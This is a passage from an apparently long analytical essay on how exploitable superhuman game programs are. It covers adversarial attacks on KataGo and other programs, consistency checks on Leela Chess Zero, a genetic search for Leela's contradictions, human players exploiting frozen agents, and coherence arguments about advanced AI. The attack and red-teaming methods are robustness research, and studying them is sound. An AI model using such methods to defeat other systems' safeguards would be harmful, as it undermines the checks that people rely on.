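He won one of 20 games, so his true chance of winning a game could have been as high as 25%, at 95% confidence, if it stayed the same throughout. The result practically rules out that he found a plan that wins most games, but it is weaker evidence about whether such a plan exists. According to Infobae, Ataraxos also won 39 games and lost two against top players at the world championship, but those games again tested it against the methods of strong Stratego players. No one seems to have published a result from an attacker trained to beat Ataraxos, although the paper appeared in *Nature* in October 2026 and may prompt one.

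### Plain self-play in Generals.io

Ataraxos was trained without a league. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) investigated whether an agent for a real-time strategy game needs one. In Generals.io, two players each start with one cell on a grid, called the general. They expand, build armies and try to capture each other's general. Both move at the same time, twice a second, and see only their own cells and adjacent ones. A public scoreboard shows how much land and how many units each player has.

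The agent learned by a standard policy-gradient method, playing only against its current self, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. A term in the training objective encouraged randomness, which kept the agent from settling too soon on a narrow strategy. Training began with the two generals close together and moved their starting positions farther apart over five stages, because an untrained agent would otherwise hardly ever capture one. Training took seven days on four graphics processors.

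Straka and colleagues deployed a running average of the network's parameters over roughly the last thousand rounds of training, rather than the latest network. They suspect that this average keeps some of the skill against opponents that the current network no longer meets. Other systems use past opponents for this purpose. From the 4,000th round onwards, the average beat the latest network at every check in all three large runs, by a mean of 65 rating points, which corresponds to winning about 59% of games. By the end of training, the lead had shrunk to 32 points. However, the proofs about averages of strategies in fictitious play do not apply here, because an average of parameters is a single new strategy.

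The agent then played on the game's public ranking ladder from 8 April to 8 June 2026 and came first in all ten weekly standings. It won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. The table shows its record against human opponents in that period, grouped by rating, and its full record up to September against the two highest-rated players.

| Opponents | Wins | Losses | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated 100 or more | 110 | 48 | 69.6% |
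| Rated 90–99 | 263 | 67 | 79.7% |
| Rated 80–89 | 198 | 37 | 84.3% |
| Rated below 80 | 306 | 40 | 88.4% |
| Mithraaaa | 189 | 67 | 73.8% |
| shimatetsu | 32 | 18 | 64.0% |

Charles University's *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* gives a different total for the two top players, 199 wins and 70 losses, but the win rate is nearly the same.

Individual players' records are better evidence of exploitability than the overall win rate, because the same network played throughout and anyone could watch its recorded games, so a player who found a weakness could have used it repeatedly. None of the 24 opponents who played at least ten games in the two months won more than they lost. The best record among them was nine wins in 21 games. Mithraaaa, whom the community regards as the best player ever, had by far the most practice against the agent and still lost five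 of seven further games after the two months ended. Shimatetsu lost seven of eight.

The strongest human did not learn to beat the agent in 256 games. But ladder players have a reason to stick to what they already do well, because every failed experiment lowers their rating. The agent's losses to players rated below 80 are also hard to interpret. Some of the 40 losses may be bad luck, since a player can find the enemy general by chance in the fog. Others may contain a mistake that a more deliberate opponent could cause at will.

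Such mistakes seem worth looking for, because the developers of an older agent for the same game reported that self-play on wins and losses alone had produced an overly aggressive, exploitable strategy. They added rewards for land and army size, and the resulting agent won 71.9% of its games against the one without them. The new agent trained for much longer without these rewards and beat the older one 22–1 in a test series, where its one loss was due to a failed connection. Straka and colleagues do not report trying to train an attacker against their own agent, so it remains open whether longer training removed the weakness or only made it harder for people to find.

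### What people can find that attackers miss

A person who repeatedly beats a frozen program establishes a lower bound on its exploitability, just as a trained attacker does. People may also find a weakness sooner. The visitors who led creeps around the map in 2017 already understood what creeps and towers do, so they could guess that the bot would respond badly and test the guess in one game. An attacker that starts from random play might need an enormous number of games before it happened to lead creeps around for long enough to win.

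KataGo's users failed for years to find the ring attack, which an adversary program later found. The adversary only needed moves that worked against KataGo, whereas strong human players have learned to avoid positions that would lose to a competent opponent. Those may be the positions for which a self-play program is least prepared.

When an attack by a trained program fails, there is also a record of how much computation it used, how many games it played and which victims it practised on, so other researchers can repeat it with ten times as much training. But nobody knows how many of the Arena's teams were trying to find a weakness, how many ideas Niemeijer tested in his 20 games or how many players on the Generals.io ladder gave up after one odd experiment. The human players' results put a limit on how easily people would come across a weakness, but they don't show how much computation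 an attack would take.

Generals.io is now a good game for comparing tests by human opponents with tests by trained attackers. Straka and colleagues have released their training code and a simulator that runs over 40 million turns a second on one graphics processor. Their agent took only 28 GPU-days to train, though on newer processors than those in the Go studies. A researcher could freeze such an agent, train an attacker against it for the same 28 GPU-days and see whether the attacker wins more often than the most successful human, who won nine of 21 games.

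## Inconsistent evaluations in superhuman chess programs

Researchers can also look for inconsistencies in a program's evaluations without playing against it. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023), Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr did this for chess. Chess programs are so strong that people often can't tell whether a single evaluation is right, so the researchers compared evaluations with one another. If the rules of chess guarantee that two positions have the same true value and a program rates them differently, at least one rating is wrong.

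Fluri and colleagues write the general principle as

$$P(x_1, x_2, \dots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \dots)$$

Here $P$ is a relation between positions, such as one being the mirror image of the other, and $Q$ is the relation that must then hold between their true values, such as equality. The program's evaluations $f$ are consistent if they satisfy $Q$ whenever the positions satisfy $P$. A counterexample proves that at least one of the evaluations is wrong, but doesn't show which. A program that passes every check may still be wrong, because it can make the same mistake in both positions.

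### Four checks on Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero. It evaluates a position with a number $q$ between −1 and 1, where 1 is a certain win for the player to move. Fluri and colleagues gave it 400 visits per position and switched off the features that make its search vary from run to run. They compared evaluations rather than chosen moves. Their post, also titled *Evaluating superhuman models with consistency checks*, explains that two very different evaluations can lead to the same move, and that a tiny change in evaluation can make a program switch between two equally good moves.

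They used four checks:

- Position mirroring gives White's set-up to Black and Black's to White, along with the turn to move. The player to move faces the same problem as before.
- Board transformation rotates or reflects a position without pawns or castling rights. Only pawns and castling give a chessboard a direction, so the value stays the same.
- The forced-move check compares a position in which only one move is legal with the position after that move.
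- The recommended-move check does the same with the move that Leela considers best.

For board transformations, the researchers generated random positions with four pieces a side and recorded the largest difference in rating among the transformed versions. The other positions came from master-level middlegames. The table shows how often the two ratings differed by more than a given amount, on a scale where the largest possible difference is 2.

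| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformation | 200,000 | 19.1% | 6.2% | 0.6% | 0.08% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.7% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 7.1% | 0.2% | 0.02% | under 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Leela was therefore consistent most of the time, but 0.02% of 400,000 positions is still about 80 large contradictions. The first two rows are not strictly comparable, because each pawnless position had several chances to produce a large difference and such positions rarely occur in the games Leela learned from.

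In one pawnless position, Leela gave White a 1% chance of winning. After a rotation of the board, it gave White 71%. Fluri and colleagues calculated these percentages from $q$ and Leela's estimate $d$ of the chance of a draw:

$$p_{\text{win}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(q + 1 - d)$$

Rotating the position does not change White's true chance of winning, so at least one of the two estimates, 1% and 71%, must be off by at least 35 percentage points. Under perfect play the error is larger, because White either wins, which puts the first estimate off by 99 points, or does not, which puts the second off by 71.

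The recommended-move check gives less direct evidence of incoherence. After the move, Leela starts a new search one step further into the game, so it may find something the first search missed. A large drop in its evaluation is still a contradiction, like KataGo's sudden falls from near-certain victory in the ring games.

### More search, fewer contradictions

Fluri and colleagues repeated the recommended-move check with different amounts of search. With a single visit, which amounts to no search, 11.2% of the pairs differed by more than 0.25. That share fell to 0.5% with 100 visits, 0.2% with 400 and 0.03% with 3,200. The share that differed by more than 0.05 fell more slowly, from 19.5% with 400 visits to 6.5% with 3,200.

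A chess player commenting on the post objected that Leela might not be superhuman even at 1,600 visits. One of the researchers roughly estimated that a 2021 version would have a human rating of about 3,000 with 100 visits and 3,300 with 1,000. The commenter later agreed that the tested settings were almost certainly superhuman, but had also run a similar version of Leela on one of the mirrored examples. With about 12,000 visits, which took a few seconds on a home computer, it found the winning move in both positions. At least some of the contradictions would therefore disappear at the search levels that players use for serious analysis.

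Stockfish, Leela's main rival, also failed all four checks. Fluri and colleagues tested one version with a neural network and another with an evaluation function written by human experts, each with enough search to match Leela's strength at 400 visits. The hand-written version was more consistent, but it examined about 50 times as many positions. When they gave both versions the same search, the hand-written one lost its advantage and did much worse on rotated and reflected boards. Any program that estimates values and searches only part of the game can therefore produce these contradictions, whether or not it learns by self-play.

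### Looking for contradictions on purpose

Random sampling is an inefficient way to find inconsistencies because a strong program rates most positions consistently, so Fluri and colleagues also tried a genetic algorithm. It started with 1,000 random pawnless boards and scored each by how much Leela's rating changed when the board was rotated 180 degrees. In each generation, it kept high-scoring boards, swapped pieces between pairs of them and made small random changes. It ran for up to 20 generations before starting again.

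With 1,600 visits per position, 0.2% to 0.5% of the boards in three runs produced differences above 0.5, compared with 0.05% of randomly sampled boards. An earlier version of the paper reported up to 40 times as many large failures as random search, but this ratio was imprecise because its random search had found such failures in only about five of 50,000 boards (0.01%).

The genetic algorithm also found fewer small differences than random sampling, with about 9% of boards above 0.05 compared with 15%, possibly because it targeted a single rotation. Its large failures could include many near-copies, since each generation descends from the last. The experiment shows that a directed search finds severe contradictions more efficiently, but not how many separate weaknesses it found.

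### Puzzles that AlphaZero misjudged

A program can also make errors that cannot be found by mirroring or rotating the position. Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, tested AlphaZero on puzzles that chess players had composed or collected to confuse computers. Many were fortresses, positions in which the weaker side can hold a draw by keeping the opponent out. With a million simulations per position, a version of AlphaZero trained on a reduced schedule solved about 12% of a small set of multi-step puzzles and about 4% of a set based on two positions associated with the physicist Roger Penrose.

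In the original Penrose position, White has far fewer pieces but can draw by moving the king only to light squares. AlphaZero's value head incorrectly predicted a win for White, but after the search, the program predicted a loss, which was also incorrect.

Zahavy and colleagues then let AlphaZero start self-play games from the puzzle positions, without showing it the solutions, and it solved 76% of the multi-step puzzles and 96% of the Penrose set. Self-play could therefore correct most of these errors once it reached the relevant positions. KataGo's developer used a similar remedy against ring attacks, and it seems to have similar limits. After training on a random part of the Penrose set, AlphaZero solved 88% of the rest, but when it was trained on one of the two basic Penrose positions and tested on the other, it solved only 12%.

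Some puzzles remained difficult because they require a long series of correct moves, which self-play seldom finds by chance. Starting games from intermediate positions and choosing moves more randomly raised the success rate on the multi-step puzzles to 94%. Zahavy and colleagues conclude that nothing fundamental prevents AlphaZero from solving such positions, but that its training explores too little and what it learns does not carry over well to unfamiliar positions.

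### A team of different players

Their proposed remedy was to train up to ten players in one network. An extra input tells the network which player it represents, and every player except one receives a bonus for playing differently from its most similar teammate. For player $i$ and that teammate $j$, the bonus is

$$r_d^i = \left(1 - \left(\frac{\lVert\psi^i - \psi^j\rVert}{\ell_0}\right)^3\right)\phi \cdot (\psi^i - \psi^j)$$

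Here $\phi$ describes where the pieces stand after a move, and $\psi^i$ is the average of $\phi$ over player $i$'s games. If the two players are closer than the target distance $\ell_0$, the bonus favours piece placements that are more typical of player $i$. The bonus is zero at the target distance and changes sign beyond it, which draws the players back together. Each player also receives the usual reward for winning, so that it does not play badly just to be different.

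To solve a puzzle, each player searches the position separately, and a simple rule chooses one answer based on the search results. With full training and 100 million simulations, the team's success rate on a set of 200 hard puzzles was about 9 percentage points higher than that of the player without the bonus alone. On the other four sets, the gain was under 2 points or absent. Picking a correct player's answer whenever there was one would have solved more puzzles, so the team often found a correct answer that the rule failed to select.

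In matches from 74 openings, the team was about 50 rating points stronger than AlphaZero, and the player without the bonus was about 30 points stronger. About 20 points of the team's gain depended on many trial games, because the team chose its player for each opening using the results of other games against the same AlphaZero in that opening. Zahavy and colleagues also found that more elaborate ways of matching players in training were not substantially better than simple self-play, perhaps because chess is largely transitive. They did not train an attacker against the team.

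### Which contradictions an opponent could use

An opponent can use a contradiction only if it leads the program to a worse move and the opponent can reach the position in a game. Strong players seldom reach endings with four pieces a side and no pawns, and the opponent cannot rotate the board during a game. The original Penrose position is even less of a practical threat, since Black has three bishops on dark squares and would have to promote two pawns to bishops to get them.

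One of Leela's failures passed both tests. In a position from a master-level game, Leela recommended a rook move for Black and estimated Black's chance of winning at 68%. After the move, its estimate was 0%, because White could now force checkmate. A program playing with these settings would have made the losing move.

Such failures are probably rare in normal games. If a game contains 25 middlegame decisions for Leela and each has a 0.02% chance of a contradiction above 0.5, about one game in 200 would contain one. Many of these would be harmless, for instance because the position was already lost. But this estimate applies only to opponents who are not looking for the mistake. KataGo's ring error was also rare until an adversary learned to set it up in nearly every game.

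Comparing mirrored positions would probably have missed the ring error, since a network that misjudges a ring is likely to misjudge its mirror image too. To find the contradiction, researchers had to compare the ring with a broken one, and they thought to do so only because an adversary had already exposed the error.

Human players have sometimes exploited chess programs in a similar way. Zahavy and colleagues recount that in 2008 the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura beat Rybka, then the top program, by closing the position and offering sacrifices until Rybka pressed too hard for a win. A bad evaluation can also harm someone who relies on it. In the 2004 world championship match, Vladimir Kramnik prepared a line that his program rated as winning for him. Peter Leko let his own program calculate for longer, found a mating attack and won the game.

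Researchers can measure a program's errors directly where perfect play is known. *On the Road to Perfection* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) compared Leela's moves, with and without search, to tables of perfect play for endgames of three and four pieces. This comparison identifies bad moves rather than conflicting ratings, but the tables cover only positions with few pieces.

### Tests since 2023

In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025), Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated an earlier set of equivalence tests on Stockfish. They confirmed its contradictions under the original conditions, which included random positions and a search only ten plies deep (a ply is one move by one player). The tests found far fewer contradictions on realistic positions and at greater depths, and stopped being effective beyond a certain depth. After studying Stockfish's code, Martin and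 colleagues called the discrepancies "not a bug, but a feature" of how modern engines explore moves, although when two equivalent positions get different ratings, at least one rating is still wrong.

Shallow search also distorted ratings in a newer version, Stockfish 17.1. *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex* (2025) examined the shuffled starting positions of a chess variant. None of the three positions Stockfish rated best for White at depth 10 remained in the top three at depth 20. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) includes computer-generated positions in which Stockfish often needs a long search to find the best line. Most of these positions have many pieces, so the difficulty probably comes from the number of possible moves. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tests the stability of chess evaluations by language models rather than dedicated chess programs.

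Leela has since become stronger. *Chessformer* (2026) reports that a new network design added over 100 rating points compared with a convolutional network Leela had used in tournaments, and that Leela beat Stockfish in several events using networks of the new design. In the 2023 tests, extra search made Leela stronger and more consistent, but a stronger network would not necessarily make it more consistent. No study published by October 2026 appears to have repeated those tests on the new networks.

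No one appears to have published an adversary trained to beat a strong chess program, either. The 2023 post suggested starting the search for one from positions where Leela's evaluations conflict.

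## Does the evidence count against the claim that exploitation makes agents coherent?

A well-known argument holds that training and competition should push capable agents towards coherence, because an agent with conflicting preferences or beliefs loses things it values to anyone who exploits the conflict. The contradictions that researchers found in KataGo and Leela pose a problem for this argument.

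Much of the argument goes back to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2008) predicted that self-improving systems would try to approximate rational economic behaviour. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, defined exploitation as an agent's loss of resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. For example, an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will keep paying for trips without improving its situation. Adversaries have an incentive to find and exploit such irrationalities, so economic competition, like natural selection, tends to make agents more rational.

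Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the idea in Arbital's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). His example is someone who prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. This person pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for pineapple, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom, and ends up with the original slice and one penny less. Yudkowsky calls this a dominated strategy, because keeping the first slice would have been better. He describes a large family of theorems connecting such self-defeating behaviour with departures from expected utility theory, in which an agent weights each outcome's value by its probability and chooses the option with the highest total.

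The argument is that exploitable behaviour makes an agent lose something, that training or competition removes such behaviour, and that the agent that remains is coherent. Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent* makes a narrower claim, which covers only dominated behaviour with an alternative that takes little compute to find, and only optimization strong and general enough to find that alternative. People should then be unable to predict any large inconsistency in a highly optimized agent, since the agent could have found and removed any that they can foresee.

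### Is a lost game the right kind of loss?

Exploitability in game theory is broader than exploitation in Omohundro's sense. A player who always chooses rock loses every round to paper, but the strategy isn't dominated, because nothing does better against scissors. Similarly, the poker programs of 2016 lost more to local best response than they would have by folding every hand, but folding would have done much worse against the other programs.

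In Go, the two notions are closer. Suppose KataGo could still win from a position but then loses its ring and the game. A strategy that plays perfectly from that position onwards, and copies KataGo everywhere else, would win from there against every opponent, while KataGo loses to at least one. This strategy is never worse than KataGo's and sometimes better, so KataGo's strategy is dominated.

The same reasoning applies to anyone who can lose a game of Go from a winning position, so the restriction to alternatives that take little computation to find matters. The ring error falls within that restriction, since Pelrine estimates that even a near-beginner might find the moves that save the ring, and Pelrine himself could predict the error well enough to exploit it. The ring attack is therefore a fair test of the argument, at least for programs that learn by self-play.

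### Mistakes that cost nothing in training

Omohundro already noted that competitors put pressure only on behaviour they are currently exploiting. In self-play, the program's only competitor is a copy of itself, which may never exploit a given mistake. Suppose misjudging a ring decides one self-play game in 100,000. Correcting the error would raise the program's win rate in training by at most 0.001 percentage points. An improvement in ordinary fighting that wins one extra game in 1,000 would raise it 100 times as much, so training will favour that improvement if the network has trouble learning both. But the same error would make the program lose almost every game against an adversary that regularly builds rings.

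Some contradictions do no harm in the game. Leela gave White a 1% chance of winning one chess position and a 71% chance in the same position rotated. Suppose Leela used those figures to price tickets that pay $1 if White wins with perfect play. A trader could buy a ticket on the first board for 1 cent, sell one on the rotated board for 71 cents and keep the 70-cent difference, because either both tickets pay or neither does. This is a Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. But Leela takes no bets, and an opponent cannot rotate the board, so its training does not penalize this contradiction. Arbital allows for such cases, saying that an inconsistency that never harms the agent may not be worth even a little computation to remove.

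Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to remove its weaknesses even if no opponent had exploited them yet. It would examine its own structure, consider every possible vulnerability, and remove those it could fix without using too many resources. None of the game programs does this. KataGo's search corrects some of the network's errors about the current position, but it leaves the network unchanged for the next game. KataGo's training began to include rings because Wu added them. Arbital counts programmers who notice wasteful behaviour as one of the pressures towards coherence, and Wu did supply that pressure here, after researchers had built an opponent of a kind that self-play lacked.

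So the argument's first step fails for agents trained only by self-play. It could still hold for an agent that looks for its own mistakes, but the game programs provide no evidence about such an agent.

### Stopping the loss without correcting the error

In both KataGo's seeded training and the nine-round experiment, victims usually learned to beat an attack once it entered their training data, but new adversaries then won with different rings.

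Whether punished behaviour disappears therefore depends on how broadly one defines the behaviour. Omohundro's traveller could stop wasting money by learning to refuse flights from Memphis to Chicago. The traveller's preferences would still be circular, so the offer of a train ticket would start the trips again. Training rewards any change that stops the loss, and a narrow change may be the easiest to learn. This fits Wu's explanation that a network learns the kinds of ring it sees and little about the others.

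The Arbital page suggests that an advanced agent would presumably notice the general pattern behind its losses, as people have. It adds that the argument does not depend on this, as long as particular cases of incoherence stand out as clear losses and optimization targets them as problems. KataGo's training did target particular cases, but the general error remained. At least for these networks, the argument does seem to depend on the agent noticing the pattern.

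Tseng and colleagues say their experiments exposed two main gaps, one in generalizing defences efficiently and the other in the diversity of training. They note that the networks failed to learn a feature that amateurs learn easily, even though many training examples depended on it.

Punishment worked better on narrower errors that involve particular shapes or sequences, such as the gift of two stones and the Flying Dagger. But researchers have tested those repairs less thoroughly than the defences against rings.

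### From avoiding losses to consistent choice

Even an agent that nobody could exploit would not have to be coherent in the full sense of expected utility theory. Defenders of the argument most often cite a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which shows that an agent whose preferences satisfy four conditions acts as if it maximized expected utility. The theorem does not involve exploitation, so defenders also have to show that an agent that violates any of the conditions will sometimes take a needless loss.

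The difficult condition is completeness, which requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. Suppose someone has no preference between a job in Paris and one in Rome, and still has none after the Paris employer lowers its offer by a dollar. No utility function fits these attitudes, because it would have to give the Rome job the same value as both Paris offers, although the person prefers the higher offer.

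This person can avoid being exploited by never accepting anything worse than an option they have already turned down. Suppose someone offers to swap the better Paris job for Rome, and then Rome for the worse Paris job. The person can take the job in Rome and then refuse the worse one in Paris, without acting against any of their preferences. Such an agent avoids the loss even though it does not maximize expected utility.

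Defenders of the argument can still make a weaker claim. An agent that always pays for what it prefers must avoid circular preferences, or it can end up paying repeatedly to return to where it started, and Dutch books do connect inconsistent probabilities with guaranteed losses. This weaker claim is enough for the Go results, because a program trained to win clearly prefers winning to losing, and its errors lie in its estimates of who is winning. The objection about completeness therefore doesn't explain the ring attack, but it matters to anyone who infers from good play in games that an agent will have complete and consistent preferences about everything else.

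That inference also has a simpler problem. Cepheus is almost unexploitable in limit hold'em but has no strategy for no-limit hold'em. Its consistency comes from computing a strategy for every decision in one game, which didn't require it to be consistent in general.

Whether an agent counts as coherent also depends on which goal one assumes. As AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains, any history of behaviour is consistent with some utility function, such as one that rates that history above all others. A Go program that resigns every game is coherent if its goal is to resign. The claim can therefore be tested only once the goal is fixed, and in games the rules fix it. An agent with many goals, or with goals that nobody has written down, would be much harder to test.

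### Not enough compute, or the wrong method

The argument could still be right about where training leads. On this view, self-play programs are exploitable because they have met too few opponents, which developers can correct with more compute and better methods. Limit hold'em is the best example. The general approach behind the exploitable Polaris led to Cepheus once researchers used far more computation and no abstraction. The trend also appears where nobody can calculate the worst case. Solly's attackers won less against later copies, and in Czempin and Gleave's experiments, adversaries needed more training to beat victims that had faced a larger population.

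Attacks on Go programs also came to require more compute. Tseng and colleagues estimate that the original ring adversary took about 10% as much compute as its victim, and that the ninth adversary in their series took 26%. But the increase depends on how much the victim searches. Against the final victim with 256 visits, the adversary that leaves its stones in atari was winning over 60% of its games after about 500 GPU-days. Tseng and colleagues note that this was sooner than the original adversary had learned to beat the undefended network. Getting the same adversary to work against 1,024 visits took slightly more than four times the compute, largely because the training games required more compute. The defence seems to have made the program harder to beat only when it searches a lot.

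Developers of Go programs cannot repeat what worked for Cepheus, because Go has far too many positions to work through one by one. More compute can allow more rounds of attack and repair, but after nine rounds the victim still could not defend against rings in general. If the optimistic view is right, then over a longer series with more varied attackers, each new attack should require steadily more compute relative to the amount used to train the victim.

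### The attacker's advantage

Tseng and colleagues, including Adam Gleave, are more pessimistic. They chose Go because it should favour the defender. The programs are far stronger than people in ordinary play, and an attacker can only make legal moves. A Go program also faces no inherent trade-off between playing well and resisting attack, whereas an image classifier may have to give up some accuracy on ordinary images to resist manipulated ones. Even so, none of their three defences withstood a newly trained adversary. Image classifiers and language models were also still vulnerable to adversarial inputs in 2024, when the paper was written. Tseng and colleagues conclude that developers cannot rely on greater average ability and simple defences to make a system robust.

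Part of the attacker's advantage comes from choosing a plan after seeing the finished program. The experiments make this advantage look slightly larger than it is, because the researchers always finished with an attack. If Tseng and colleagues had stopped one step earlier, their series would have ended with a victim that beat every adversary up to that point.

But their order is realistic, because developers release a program and anyone with a copy can then study it for as long as they like. On the pessimistic reading, competition may keep penalizing one inconsistency after another without ever producing a coherent agent. Nine rounds cannot establish that, and the ring attack exploits only one family of errors in one game. The rounds do show that an agent can lose through many versions of the same mistake, learn from each loss and still make the mistake.

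### Is a frozen victim a fair test?

All these attacks targeted programs that could not learn from their losses. The adversaries played as many games as they needed, and most of them could query the victim's network at will. One online commenter on Pelrine's wins imagined an attacker who could query a simulated copy of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times. Such an attacker would surely find ways to beat the copy. The real Carlsen would change his openings after a loss or two, and a learning program might do the same.

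Wang and colleagues defend their set-up by noting that developers commonly release trained programs with fixed parameters. Another commenter also doubted the comparison with Carlsen. Millions of queries would reveal flaws in his play, but probably ones that only another very strong grandmaster could exploit, while KataGo lost to an adversary that beginners can beat.

The human replications answer part of the objection. Pelrine won without querying the program during his games, and he also beat Leela Zero, which was not used to train the adversary he had learned from. He could therefore exploit the weakness without any access, although finding it had taken a great deal. But the programs he played did not learn between games, and a person who kept losing to the same plan would have tried something else.

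In the nine-round experiment, a victim needed about 31 GPU-days of training to learn to beat the newest adversary, which about 60 of the same GPUs could do overnight. A program that learned between games, updating every night, could therefore make each attack obsolete within a day, and a trained attacker would have to use many times as much compute as the defender to stay ahead.

A human attacker might do better. Pelrine won with the large ring on his third attempt against the December 2023 network, so he can switch between kinds of ring much more easily than the network can. An attacker could also mislead a program that learns from recent games by using a harmless plan and losing on purpose. Tseng and colleagues suggested defences that keep learning during an attack but did not test any, so nobody knows which side would gain more.

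The objection matters more for the coherence argument than for the security of Go programs. Omohundro's argument is about agents that change themselves, while a frozen program shows only which weaknesses its training did not remove. KataGo's main training run is the closest thing to a learning agent in the Go studies, and it also remained vulnerable to new attacks.

### Were the programs superhuman?

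Some people responded to Pelrine's wins by denying that any Go program was superhuman. Wang and colleagues had called KataGo superhuman because of its results against ordinary opponents. ELF OpenGo won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. KataGo beat ELF OpenGo after 513 GPU-days of training, about 3% of the training that the attacked network eventually received.

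The critics replied that a program cannot be superhuman if a strong amateur can beat it almost every time. Others objected that the amateur, Pelrine, had help, since a trained adversary had found the method. One commenter thought the help made no difference, because a chess player who prepares an opening with a computer still gets the point for winning, and Pelrine had to understand the plan and carry it out himself.

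Ratings cannot settle the question, because they are reliable only if strength is transitive. The ring adversary won 3.5% of its games against ELF OpenGo. A player who won 3.5% of games against the top-rated human in early 2023 would have had a rating of about 3,250, high enough for the world's top 250, but Go beginners can beat the adversary. One side is describing KataGo's ordinary games, in which it is far stronger than any human, and the other is describing its losing mistakes, which an ordinary player would avoid. Tseng and colleagues distinguish the two by calling their programs superhuman in average play and testing separately for human robustness.

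The choice of word also affects the coherence argument. A defender could say that KataGo was never capable enough for the argument to apply. Arbital describes an exception for a powerful system that people build by running fixed algorithms on a lot of computing power and then prevent from improving itself, which is a fair description of KataGo. But if every exploitable program counts as insufficiently capable or optimized, no result could count against the claim. Its defenders need to say in advance how much capability or optimization is enough, without using the absence of exploits as the measure.
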